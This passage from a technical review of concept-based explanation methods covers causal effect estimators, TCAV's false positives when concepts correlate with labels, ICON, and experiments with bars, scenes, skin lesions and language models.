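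The formula also needs examples of every combination of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, most of which will not occur in a typical dataset. If every horizontal bar is red, there is no green horizontal bar to compare it with. A regression can fill such gaps by assuming a pattern. For example, Abraham and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from all the concept labels, then change one label to see how the prediction changes. The estimate for a combination that never occurs then depends on the assumed pattern being right.

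### Generative models: Dec-CaCE and EncDec-CaCE

Goyal and colleagues' estimators replace the unknown process g with one that a neural network learns from images. The network is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image and its class and concept labels into a short list of numbers, z. Its decoder turns z and the two labels back into an image. Ideally, z contains whatever the labels leave out, such as the position of a bar.

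Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. The analyst draws z at random, picks a class label l, and decodes two images that have the same z and l but different concept labels. The estimate is the average difference in the classifier's output over many such pairs:

Dec-CaCE = average of f(D(z, C = 1, l)) − f(D(z, C = 0, l))

where D is the decoder. Keeping the class label fixed is essential. A decoder that had learned from the 90/10 bar data and received only the instruction "red" would mostly draw horizontal bars, and the change in output would include the effect of orientation.

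EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image. The encoder finds its z, the analyst switches the concept label, and the decoder generates the counterfactual. The estimate is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the counterfactual, signed so that it always measures the effect of adding the concept. The analyst can calculate this effect for one image or for a chosen group, such as the images the classifier gets wrong. However, the method compares a real image with a decoded one, so if the decoder blurs fine detail, the estimate will include any effect of the blur. Dec-CaCE avoids this problem because both of its images come from the decoder.

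When whole images are too complex to generate well, Goyal and colleagues train the autoencoder on activations from a middle layer of the classifier. The classifier's later layers can then process the decoded activations. This requires access to the classifier's internal layers, whereas the pixel version works with any classifier.

### Matching

Matching uses an existing example as an approximate counterfactual. To estimate how better service would change a restaurant review's score, an analyst finds a similar review that praises the service and subtracts the original review's score from the matched review's score.

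Gat and colleagues illustrate this with a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. A suitable match praises the food, the atmosphere and the service, but it is about pizza, which may also affect the score. Averaging over several matches reduces such accidental differences, but using too many brings in less similar reviews.

Most of the difficulty is in defining "similar". Toker and colleagues compare methods that use a language model's numerical representation of the whole text with methods that compare predicted concept values. One of the concept-value methods requires all the other concepts to match, with at most one exception. In the CV example, this would usually hold education constant as well as race and age, so the result would be closer to gender's direct effect than to its total effect.

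Gat and colleagues train a representation for matching. A language model writes counterfactual versions of each training text, and training moves the text's representation closer to those of its counterfactuals and further from those of texts in which the wrong concept has changed. The language model is needed only during training, so finding a match can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating a counterfactual. But matching has the same weakness as the back-door formula, since a confounder that the similarity measure does not capture can still differ between the matched texts.

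### Rewriting with a language model

Language models can also write the counterfactual directly. Gat and colleagues tell the model which concept to change and which confounders to leave unchanged. They can also name the mediators and allow them to change.

Toker and colleagues tried four instructions for the model that rewrote their CVs: change the concept, with no further guidance; keep all other concepts fixed; keep only the confounders fixed; or keep the confounders fixed and name the mediators, which may change. Keeping all other concepts fixed had a slightly lower average error than naming the mediators, 0.54 against 0.57, where 0 is perfect. They nevertheless describe naming the mediators as the best option, and it should suit total effects, which served as the reference. A possible reason for its higher error is that the rewriting model did not know the dataset's artificial rules,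 so it could only guess how education should change with gender.

Rewriters also make changes that nobody requested. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they asked it to change. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), deals with this by rewriting each text twice. They designed it for reward models, which score language models' answers to help train those models.

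They tested it on film reviews, using a concept that should have practically no effect on the reward: whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. RATE then has GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. This third version also had no typos and a reward of −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of 0.

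In symbols, if R is the reward and Re(y, w) is text y rewritten to have concept value w, the estimate for a text that has the concept is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a text without the concept it is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The averages of these differences estimate the effects on the treated and the untreated. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, both the conditional difference and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while RATE stayed close to zero.

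RATE does not require a list of confounders, but the proof that it is unbiased makes two assumptions. The first is that the unrequested changes follow the same distribution in both directions. A rewriter that lengthened reviews when making them positive and shortened them when making them negative would violate this, and RATE would include the effect of length in its estimate for sentiment. The second is that the effects of the concept and the unrequested changes on the reward are additive. If a reward model responded to sentiment only in texts without typos, RATE would overestimate the effect of sentiment on the reward for the original, misspelt texts.

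On leading reward models, the conditional difference gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may largely result from confounded evaluations.

### Methods that use only labelled examples

Bahadori and Heckerman address a different source of confounding, in which something in the picture distorts the concept labels. In one of their examples, the colour and reflections in a photograph of a pelagic cormorant led an annotator to mark the bird's back as definitely green, although the species' average score for a green back was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

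In their causal diagram, the class y (the species) determines the true concepts d, and these help to determine the image x. A hidden confounder u, such as the lighting, affects both the image and the recorded concept labels c:

c = d + h(u)

To remove h(u), they use the class as an instrument, a variable related to the true concepts but independent of the confounder. They first replace each concept label with its expected value for the class, E[c | y]. If u is independent of y, the lighting adds the same constant to every class. They then train a network to predict these corrected labels from the images, and a second model to predict the species from the network's output. For the cormorant, the corrected prediction for a green back was 0.11. The correct species was among the model's top five predictions for 49.3% of birds, up from 39.5%.

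Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the corrected labels in TCAV too. This might help with bad lighting, but it would be harmful in the bar example. The expected value of "red" is 0.6 for horizontal bars and 0.4 for vertical ones, so every horizontal bar would get the label 0.6, even if it was green. The corrected "red" label would contain only information about orientation, and a concept vector trained on it would point towards orientation, which is what the classifier uses. The correction is based on the assumption that the association between concept and class is genuine, and it removes everything else. That assumption is wrong when this association is the source of the false positive.

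The independence assumption may fail even for lighting. Cormorants live near water, so green reflections may be more common in their pictures than in those of other birds. The species average would then include some of the error. The diagram also allows the class to affect the image directly, without going through the concepts. A valid instrument normally has no such path, so Bahadori and Heckerman attribute as much as they can to the concepts and only the remainder to the direct path.

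Gao and Chen address missing concepts with MCCE, the regression mentioned earlier. It takes a language model's internal representation of each text, H, and subtracts the part that the labelled concepts can predict linearly. The remainder is

(I − P)H

where I is the identity matrix and P is the projection onto the labelled concepts. A linear regression then predicts the classifier's output from the labelled concepts together with combinations of this remainder, called pseudo-concepts. To estimate an effect, the analyst changes a concept label in this regression and leaves the text as it is.

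When Gao and Chen hid two of the four concepts and explained a classifier based on the language model Llama 3, the average error was 0.82 with the pseudo-concepts and 0.95 without them. A rival method that learns from human-written counterfactuals had an error of 0.81, so MCCE did about as well without needing such counterfactuals. However, the pseudo-concepts do not remove the omitted-variable bias from the labelled concepts' weights. Gao and Chen also acknowledge that they tested the method on only one dataset.

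### How the assumptions fail

Goyal and colleagues' definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is impossible for some combinations of concepts. For example, a photograph of a normal bicycle can't lose the wheels and still show a normal bicycle. In Toker and colleagues' CVs, applicants are at least 24 and have up to 25 years of experience. Measuring the direct effect of age could therefore require a CV for a 24-year-old with 20 years of experience. A classifier will still return a score for this CV, but the score is poor evidence of how the classifier treats real applicants. Letting experience change with age would make the CV believable, but would measure the total effect of age instead.

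A generative model can also learn the correlation that it should remove. Goyal and colleagues state that their estimators assume no important hidden confounding among the concepts and labels. The earlier street photographs, in which a visible road raises the bicycle score by 0.5 and a car has no effect, violate this assumption if roads are not labeled. Suppose a decoder reproduces these images perfectly but has only bicycle and car labels. If the analyst draws z independently of the labels, switching the car label on will raise the share of pictures with roads from 30% to 90%. Dec-CaCE will then be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, the same error as when an analyst controls only for bicycles, and a better decoder would not reduce it.

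Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests, which they ran on pictures of coloured handwritten digits. The first measures the effect of the class label, which should be large because changing a 3 into a 7 should change the classifier's output. They expected an average effect near the upper limit of 0.2 and found 0.152. (The limit is presumably 0.2 because one of the ten class scores can fall from 1 to 0 while another rises from 0 to 1, an average change of 2/10.) The second test measures the effect of a dummy concept that appears at random in half of the pictures of every digit. This concept gives no information about the digit, so its effect should be close to zero, and the estimate was 0.003.

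Goyal and colleagues take a failed test to mean that the estimate is probably far off, but they warn that passing does not show it is right. The street decoder would pass both tests, because switching the bicycle label would change the bicycle score considerably, and a random dummy mark would have no effect since it is unrelated to roads. The estimate for "car" would still be 0.30 instead of 0.

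## Experiments in which a concept is made to correlate with the label

The false positive in the two-activation network follows from arithmetic. To test whether trained networks also produce it, researchers set how often a concept appears with a label, train a classifier on the resulting images, and measure how changing the concept affects the output. The finding that correlated concepts can mislead global explanations goes back to experiments that Goyal and colleagues ran in 2019 and 2020 with coloured bars, coloured digits, objects pasted into scenes, and faces.

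### Coloured bars and pasted objects

Goyal and colleagues trained a small network to classify bars as horizontal or vertical, and varied the share of red bars in each class. They measured the exact effect of colour on the network's output by redrawing each test bar in the other colour.

With balanced colours, the effect of colour was zero, and TCAV also indicated that colour played no part. When 90% of the horizontal and 10% of the vertical bars were red, the network still learned to ignore colour, given enough training data. The effect was still zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. With a 99/1 split, the network did rely on colour, and repainting a bar changed its output by 0.585 on average. The TCAV score was again 1.0, so an auditor with only that score could not have told the network that ignored colour from the one that used it.

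The second set of images was more natural. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always the same object at the same size and in the same place. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. With two randomly chosen scenes, the classifier could usually tell them apart without the object and did not use it. They then fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network that already recognised 100 kinds of scene, to distinguish bathrooms from showers.

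The table's first column shows the share of images in each class that have the concept (red, or the pasted object). The effects are on the score for "horizontal" or "bathroom".

| Images with the concept | True effect | Dec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% / 40% | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.213 | 0.766 |
| Bars, 99% / 50% | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.699 | 0.968 |
| Bars, 98% / 2% | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.987 | 0.967 |
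| Bars, 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 0.592 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Scenes, 60% / 40% | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.150 | 0.750 |
| Scenes, 99% / 50% | 0.226 | 0.173 | 0.365 | 1.000 |
| Scenes, 95% / 5% | 0.489 | 0.484 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Scenes, 98% / 2% | 0.584 | 0.520 | 0.711 | 1.000 |
| Scenes, 99% / 1% | 0.611 | 0.542 | 0.741 | 1.000 |

For the 60/40 bars, the conditional difference (ConExp) is 0.213, close to the 0.20 expected from a classifier that ignores colour. Here ConExp attributes an effect to a concept that has none. For the 99/1 bars, colour does have an effect, but ConExp overstates it. The value of 1.000 suggests that colour fully determines the output, but repainting the bars moves the output a little over half of the way. A classifier that used only orientation would have a ConExp of 0.98 on the same bars, so a value near 1 is almost no evidence of whether colour matters.

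Still, the conditional difference ranked the classifiers correctly in both experiments. For the scenes, it overestimated the effect by 0.07 to 0.15 each time, whereas TCAV gave the same score of 1.000 to four classifiers whose true effects ranged from 0.226 to 0.611. Ranking classifiers correctly is of limited use to an auditor, who usually wants to compare several concepts in one classifier, because each concept has its own correlation with the label and therefore its own error.

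Dec-CaCE, the estimator that decodes pairs of images differing only in the concept label, was within 0.07 of the true effect in every row. EncDec-CaCE, which starts from a real image, did much worse on the bars, giving 0.304 instead of 0.585 for the 99/1 split and 0.041 instead of 0.395 for the 99/50 split. The second error would have led an auditor to clear a classifier that used a shortcut. The encoder may have stored the colour in z along with everything else, so that switching the label changed the decoded picture too little. For the scenes, EncDec-CaCE was within 0.06 of the truth when it worked on pixels, but up to 0.21 too low when it worked on the classifier's activations.

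These conditions favoured a generative model, because only one concept varied along with the class and the decoder received labels for both. There was no unlabelled confounder like the roads that misled the street decoder, so Dec-CaCE's small errors here are little evidence of how accurate it would be on datasets with hidden confounders.

Coloured digits also allow an exact reference, because anyone can redraw a digit in another colour. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, allows no exact reference, so Goyal and colleagues took their reference from StarGAN, a generative network that edits attributes of a face. A close match on CelebA therefore means that the estimates from two generative models agree. If both models had learned from the photographs that lipstick goes with long hair, both might lengthen the hair when adding lipstick, and their estimates would then match but be wrong.

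### Counting signs and measuring sizes

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, because its neutral value is 0.5 and the other measures' is 0. Rane and colleagues put TCAV on a comparable scale by dividing its distance from 0.5 by 0.5. On that scale, TCAV's score for the 60/40 bars is 0.53 instead of 0.766, which is still far from the true effect of zero.

TCAV counts only signs, so its score of 1.0 for the 99/1 bars is not strictly an error. Colour could get that score with an effect of 0.585 or 0.001. Even the score of 1.0 for the 90/10 bars might be correct in this narrow sense, if colour had a slight positive effect that rounds to zero.

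Schrouff and colleagues studied this using the same kind of bars. In their data, colour was independent of orientation, so there was no confounding. Recolouring a bar changed the network's output by only 0.0011 on average, yet TCAV found colour significant in two of the network's three layers. Its influence was positive in the first two layers and negative in the last. When they retrained the concept vectors on resampled images, the scores of irrelevant concepts tended to jump between 0 and 1 instead of staying near 0.5.

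They then replaced the count of signs with a measure of size. Their method follows a straight path in activation space from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the image being explained, and adds up the changes in the output that go with movement in the concept's direction. With this measure, colour scored close to 0, while orientation scored about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

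Some of TCAV's false positives on the bars may therefore come from counting signs rather than from confounding. The two studies also differ on balanced data, where Goyal and colleagues found that TCAV gave colour no role. They do not name the layer they used, and a different layer could explain the difference. Their own study provides better evidence for confounding, because TCAV gave colour no role on balanced bars but the maximum score on 90/10 bars, although neither network used colour. The size-based measure has not been tested in this way. The two datasets on which Schrouff and colleagues could check it against a known answer were both balanced, and they acknowledge that confounding can still distort the concept vectors the measure depends on.

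Goyal and colleagues also do not report a significance test against random vectors, a normal part of the TCAV procedure. The test might have removed some of their scores, but there are reasons to doubt that it would have made the method reliable. The two significant layers in the balanced experiment had passed a comparison with vectors trained on shuffled concept labels. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that TCAV's t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts tested, because it underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. A permutation test, which compares the real score directly with the scores of vectors trained on shuffled labels, reduced the rate to 0%.

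A permutation test only guards against noise. In the 60/40 data, shuffling the colour labels removes the tilt towards orientation from the comparison vectors but not from the real vector. The real vector would then pass the test because of the confounding.

### Experiments in which TCAV did well

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on images with captions that correlated with the label when they introduced the method, and it performed well. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the dataset, every cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. In others, some of the captions were replaced with random words. They trained four networks on data with different amounts of this noise, then tested each on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions should do badly.

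All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, whatever the noise level, and all had a high TCAV score for the cab image. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image rose with the noise level. The TCAV scores matched what the networks used, even though caption and label agreed perfectly in some of the training data.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, created the kind of pasted-object images that Goyal and colleagues later used. They pasted a dog into every picture of some scene types and trained a series of scene classifiers, increasing the number of types with dogs from one to ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the dog was a useful clue, and removing it cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten types had dogs, the dog was useless, and removing it cut accuracy only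 from 95% to 93%. Of the methods that Yang and Kim compared, TCAV followed this decline in importance most closely. They applied the t-test and discarded layers in which the score was not significant.

Further support comes from *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which planted signals such as a tag or a blur in medical images for estimating bone age. TCAV tests on models trained without the signals did not indicate any reliance on them, and the paper concludes that TCAV is less susceptible to false positives. However, unless someone tested for the planted signal itself, the scores of other concepts did not expose a model's reliance on it.

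These results conflict with the bars less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues trained their caption vectors on images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled, so a caption vector could not pick up anything about cabs or cucumbers. Yang and Kim trained the dog vector on 100 scenes with a dog and 100 without one, taken from a collection in which dogs appear equally often in every type of scene. In both cases the model's training data linked the concept to the label but the concept examples did not, so nothing in those examples would tilt the vector towards the label.

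The outcome also depended on what the researchers measured. Yang and Kim compared TCAV scores across classifiers, which shows whether the score falls when a concept becomes less important. A method could pass this test and still score an unimportant concept too high in every classifier.

Balanced concept examples are the simplest protection against confounding. They are easy to obtain when the concept is a dog, which can be pasted into any image, but harder when it is a patient's sex or a scanner setting, because the auditor has to use existing records.

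### How ICON divides the credit

ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), which Rane and colleagues published in August 2026, accepts such correlated records and is meant to correct for the correlations statistically. For a given layer, it estimates the share of the variation in the activations that each concept explains, taking account of the other concepts and the correct label.

The calculation begins with partial least squares, a technique for linking two large sets of correlated variables. One set, H, holds the layer's activations for every image in the audit dataset. The other, C′, holds the concept labels and the outcome. The technique looks for a weighted sum of each set such that the two sums vary together as much as possible:

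maximise Cov(Hu, C′v), where u and v are lists of weights of length 1

It then subtracts what each sum accounts for in its own set and searches the remainder for another pair. The search stops when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two sets.

A weighted sum of concepts can still combine several that overlap, such as "red" and "horizontal", so the credit for each pair has to be divided among them. ICON ranks the variables by the square of their weights in v and enters them into a regression in that order. Each variable gets credit only for the variation that earlier variables left unexplained. Adding up the credits over all pairs gives each variable a share of the layer's variance, and these shares and the unexplained remainder sum to 1.

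The colour-blind bar classifier shows why the list should include the outcome, which here is orientation. In the 60/40 data, the classifier's output depends entirely on orientation, which has a correlation of 0.2 with colour. Orientation therefore has the largest weight, enters first and explains all the variance, so colour correctly gets zero. If the analyst had listed only colour, colour would have received 0.2² = 4% of the variance.

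### ICON on simulated and skin-cancer images

Rane and colleagues first tested the method on small pictures of shapes, generated by a program whose causal rules they controlled. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the pictures, and two of these also influenced the label. The other 85 had no effect on the pictures, and so could not affect a network that saw only the pictures, but 60 of them correlated with one of the 15. They defined the true importance of a concept in a layer as the share of variance that came from setting the concept by intervention.

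They trained 90 networks and explained each with 500 pictures and 30 of the concepts. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best rival in the last two rows was partial R², which removes one concept from a regression and records how much less variance the regression explains. For the last layer before the output, it needed about 5,000 pictures to match the accuracy that ICON had with 500. The other methods lost most of their accuracy on the two confounders and on irrelevant concepts that correlated with relevant ones. Raising that correlation from 0 to 0.6 made a linear probe's scores for irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times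 higher, but ICON's at most 1.2 times higher. (The comparison with probes and concept vectors is rough, as Rane and colleagues note, because those scores are not shares of variance and part of their error comes from the difference in scale.)

ICON's advantage is confined to the internal layers, which limits its use for explaining predictions, because a network can represent a concept in an early layer and discard it later. In these simulations, concepts that were visible in the picture but irrelevant to the label made up 72 to 84% of the true importance two layers before the output, but only 1 to 2% at the output. A concept's high share of importance in an internal layer is therefore weak evidence that it affects the prediction. At the output, where the evidence is more direct, an ordinary regression did as well as ICON.

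In the skin-cancer experiment, the linear probe assigned as much as 12% of the total importance to a microscope-lens mark that was absent from the network's training data. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers on all nine audit datasets, even when the mark's correlation with melanoma was 0.94. Rane and colleagues also added a timestamp that was absent from every network's training data and had a correlation of up to 0.95 with the lens mark. ICON's scores again stayed below 1%, while ordinary TCAV scores ranged from 0.5% to 11% across the audit datasets.

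A method that gave every concept a low score would also pass these tests, so Rane and colleagues audited the networks trained on marked melanomas. As the share of marked melanomas in training rose from 0% to 90%, ICON's score for the mark at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the variance that the listed variables explained. The networks' actual reliance on the mark also rose, as the accuracy lost when the marks were absent grew from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with 10% marked melanomas to 7.0 points for the one trained with 90%.

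Both the clean network and one trained with 40% marked melanomas represented the mark in their early layers, as expected, since the mark was in the image. This representation faded about four layers before the output in the clean network but persisted to the end in the other.

### When a shortcut closely tracks the label

ICON's protection against false positives comes from a convention. When two variables overlap, the data cannot determine which one should be assigned the shared variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and assign it to the variable with the larger weight because this suits a screening tool. As a result, ICON may give too little credit to a real shortcut that correlates closely with the label if the label has the larger weight.

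A hypothetical bar classifier shows how high the price can be. Its output is 0.6 for being horizontal plus 0.4 for being red, so repainting a green bar red always raises the output by 0.4. Only the audit dataset changes:

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of red | ConExp | ICON share for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 60% / 40% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 25% |
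| 90% / 10% | 0.40 | 0.88 | 6% |
| 99% / 1% | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.6% |

The last two columns use different units, so the 31% in the first row is not an error. But as colour and orientation become harder to separate, ConExp rises and the ICON share falls. In the last row, the ICON share is below 1%, as it was for the lens mark in the network trained without lens marks. An auditor relying on this share would conclude that the classifier does not use colour, although colour accounts for 0.4 of its output.

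The result is also unstable under modest changes to the classifier. If the classifier gave 0.6 to red and 0.4 to horizontal, red would have the larger weight and enter first, and its share in the last row would jump from 0.6% to 99.4%. The conclusion would change from the classifier hardly using colour to it using almost nothing else.

The rise to 43% does not rule this out, because Rane and colleagues used a single dataset to audit all the networks that had learned the lens mark. In that dataset, only 10% of melanomas had the mark, and its correlation with melanoma was 0.30. They used strongly correlated audit data only for marks that the network had not learned. The experiments therefore show that ICON detects a learned shortcut when the correlation in the audit dataset is weak, and that it does not flag an unlearned one when the correlation is strong. They do not test whether it detects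 a learned shortcut when the correlation is strong, as it would be for an auditor whose data resemble the training data.

Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and recommend following it up with targeted tests of the concepts it flags. The hypothetical classifier is a reason to test some of the other concepts as well. If a concept has a correlation of 0.9 or more with the label, a low ICON share does not rule out that the classifier relies on it, and the auditor needs images that have the concept without the label or the label without the concept.

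## Experiments in which concepts are made to correlate with each other

The experiments described so far linked a concept to the label. Researchers also control how often two concepts occur together, to test whether the concept vectors still distinguish between the two.

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues built a picture generator called Elements for this purpose. Each picture contains four objects, and each object has a shape, a colour and a texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". To recognise a striped triangle, a network must detect that a single object is both striped and triangular, not just that the picture contains stripes and a triangle.

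They trained a small network on each of three versions of the dataset, which differ only in how "red" and "triangle" go together:

- in the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely;
- in the second, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue;
- in the third, all triangles are red and all red objects are triangles.

They then trained several vectors for each concept and averaged the cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors. The average was not positive in the first version and was small but positive in the second. In the third, the "red" and "triangle" vectors were almost as similar to each other as two vectors for the same concept.

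Even the small overlap in the second version affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in the first version, but "red" did too in the second. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used colour. They attribute the high score for "red" to the overlap between the vectors.

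Perfect accuracy is weak evidence for this. In the second version, every striped red object is a triangle, so a network could rely on colour for red objects and on shape for the others without making any mistakes. A better test would be to show the network a striped red circle, which never occurs in its training data, and see whether the score for "striped triangles" rises.

There is still good reason to suspect that the vectors mix colour with shape. The example pictures for "red" contain four red objects in shapes that occur in the dataset, so in the second version these should all be triangles. A linear classifier that separates them from random pictures can use the triangles as well as the colour. The experiment also changes the network's training data and the concept examples together, so it cannot show how much of the overlap comes from each.

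### Accurate vectors that miss the concept

The Elements vectors were good by the usual standard. Nicolson and colleagues used only layers in which the linear classifiers reached at least 90% accuracy on new pictures. To find out what such accuracy is worth, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately trained concept vectors on the wrong images. For the concept "horse", they proceeded as follows:

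1. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on a network's activations for 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. They ran it on more images without horses until it had mistaken 50 of them for horse images.
3. They trained a second classifier that used those 50 mistakes as its "horse" examples.

The second classifier is trained without images of horses, so it has to rely on things that accompany horses or resemble them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call its vector a false-positive concept vector. Across 148 kinds of object, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time on new images and the false-positive ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The false-positive classifiers thus achieved 24 of the ordinary classifiers' 31 percentage points above chance without any training examples of the concept.

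The ordinary and false-positive vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors of two related concepts, "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary vector's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. But the procedure makes the two vectors similar, because it trains the false-positive vector on images that score highly on the ordinary one. Even if the ordinary vector detected only horses and its mistakes were due to noise, the false-positive vector would tend to point the same way.

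Another of their tests avoids this circularity by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, close to chance. Some of this drop may occur because the network itself handles such unnatural images poorly, but their visualizations also suggest that the classifiers relied on backgrounds. The vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the vector for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, probably because sky often appears there.

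Accuracy on normal images can even favour the worse vector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained vectors to match the outline of the object in each image. These vectors were less accurate than the ordinary classifiers on normal images, at 63%, but more accurate on random backgrounds, at 59%.

High accuracy therefore shows that activations differ between images with and without the concept, but that difference may be due to something other than the concept. The vectors can still be useful. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved activations towards "dog", the scores for dog breeds rose about 70% of the time with every type of vector, while scores for most other classes rose about 50% of the time.

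### Recovery as the correlation rises

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how strong a correlation has to be before it interferes with finding a concept. They generated sentences with four labels: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They raised the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain step by step. Unlike in the Elements experiment, they changed only the examples used to find the concepts, not the two language models they studied, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

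Mueller and colleagues compared linear classifiers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without concept labels, to rewrite activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. To measure how well a method recovered the concepts, they found the feature that correlated most strongly with each concept and averaged these correlations, so a perfect method would score 1.

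| Method | Recovery as the two concepts become more correlated |
|---|---|
| Linear classifiers, trained on concept labels | Steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then worse; still the best method up to 0.9 |
| SpADE, an autoencoder that allows for more varied arrangements of concepts | Steady up to 0.5, then worse |
| SSAE, an autoencoder trained on the differences between pairs of inputs | Steady up to 1.0, but usually well below the linear classifiers until 0.9 |

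TCAV scores can be misleading even when concepts are only partly correlated. Mueller and colleagues suggest that analysts with the right method may not need to worry unless the correlation is nearly complete, but they measure how closely a feature follows its concept, and a slightly tilted vector can still follow its concept very closely. In the earlier two-activation network, the "red" vector from the 60/40 bars has a correlation of 0.98 with colour, yet its TCAV score is 1.0 for a class that does not depend on colour.

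Their other experiment tested the effects of changing a feature. They set the feature for one concept to five times its highest normal value and measured how strongly each concept was then present in the model's last layer. With a standard autoencoder on Pythia-70M, the effect on the intended concept was on average only 0.29 times the combined effects on the other concepts when the correlation in the examples was 0.1, and 0.31 times when it was 0.9. With another type of autoencoder, this ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.53 as the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Correlated examples can therefore make such side effects worse, but removing the correlation would not eliminate them.

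### The choice of examples

Analysts rarely choose how concepts correlate, and instead inherit the correlations from the images they use. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for the same concepts on ADE20k and Pascal, and their results show that two accurate vectors for a concept can point in very different directions. The two vectors for "rock" ranked an image with rocks above one without them 93% and 83% of the time, but their cosine similarity was −0.02. Of five randomly chosen concepts, "ceiling" had the most similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of only 0.27.

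The problem also affects explanations that don't use vectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied a method that labels each unit of a network with the concept that activates it most. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels on the two collections. One was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal.

The low similarities do not show which collection gives the better vector, or whether either is right. Some of the disagreement may also be arbitrary. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 of their concepts because the activations had far more dimensions than there were images, so many different directions fit the examples equally well.

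The images without the concept matter as much as those with it, as the earlier example with mostly horizontal green bars showed. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues prove that drawing more images of the same kinds makes a mean-difference vector vary less but does not change its expected value. Adding more badly chosen non-concept images therefore does not correct the vector's direction.

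Nicolson and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for vectors in a melanoma classifier for medical concepts such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels in the lesion). With random images as the non-concept examples, the linear classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using lesions in which experts had marked the feature as absent raised accuracy to 60 to 75%.

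However, the vectors for opposite concepts were now often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures", and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two concepts shared the same non-concept images. Both vectors may mainly have represented the presence of visible vessels. The TCAV scores looked medically sensible, since irregular features tended to raise the melanoma score, but they decided that neither set of vectors was good enough to interpret.

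### Pattern-based vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, trace some misdirected vectors to the way linear classifiers work. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. A good classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its vector is (0.71, −0.71). But adding the concept to an image changes only the first activation. If a class score equals the second activation, the derivative along this vector is −0.71, and the concept seems to lower a score that it does not affect.

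Pahde and colleagues therefore predict each activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. For a binary concept, the resulting "pattern-based" vector is the mean difference. In this example, it points in the correct direction, (1, 0).

To test this on real networks, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and brightened X-rays of hands. They treated the difference between the activations for the same image with and without the concept as the true direction. They did the same with computer-generated birds by changing one body part. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction than the classifier vectors.

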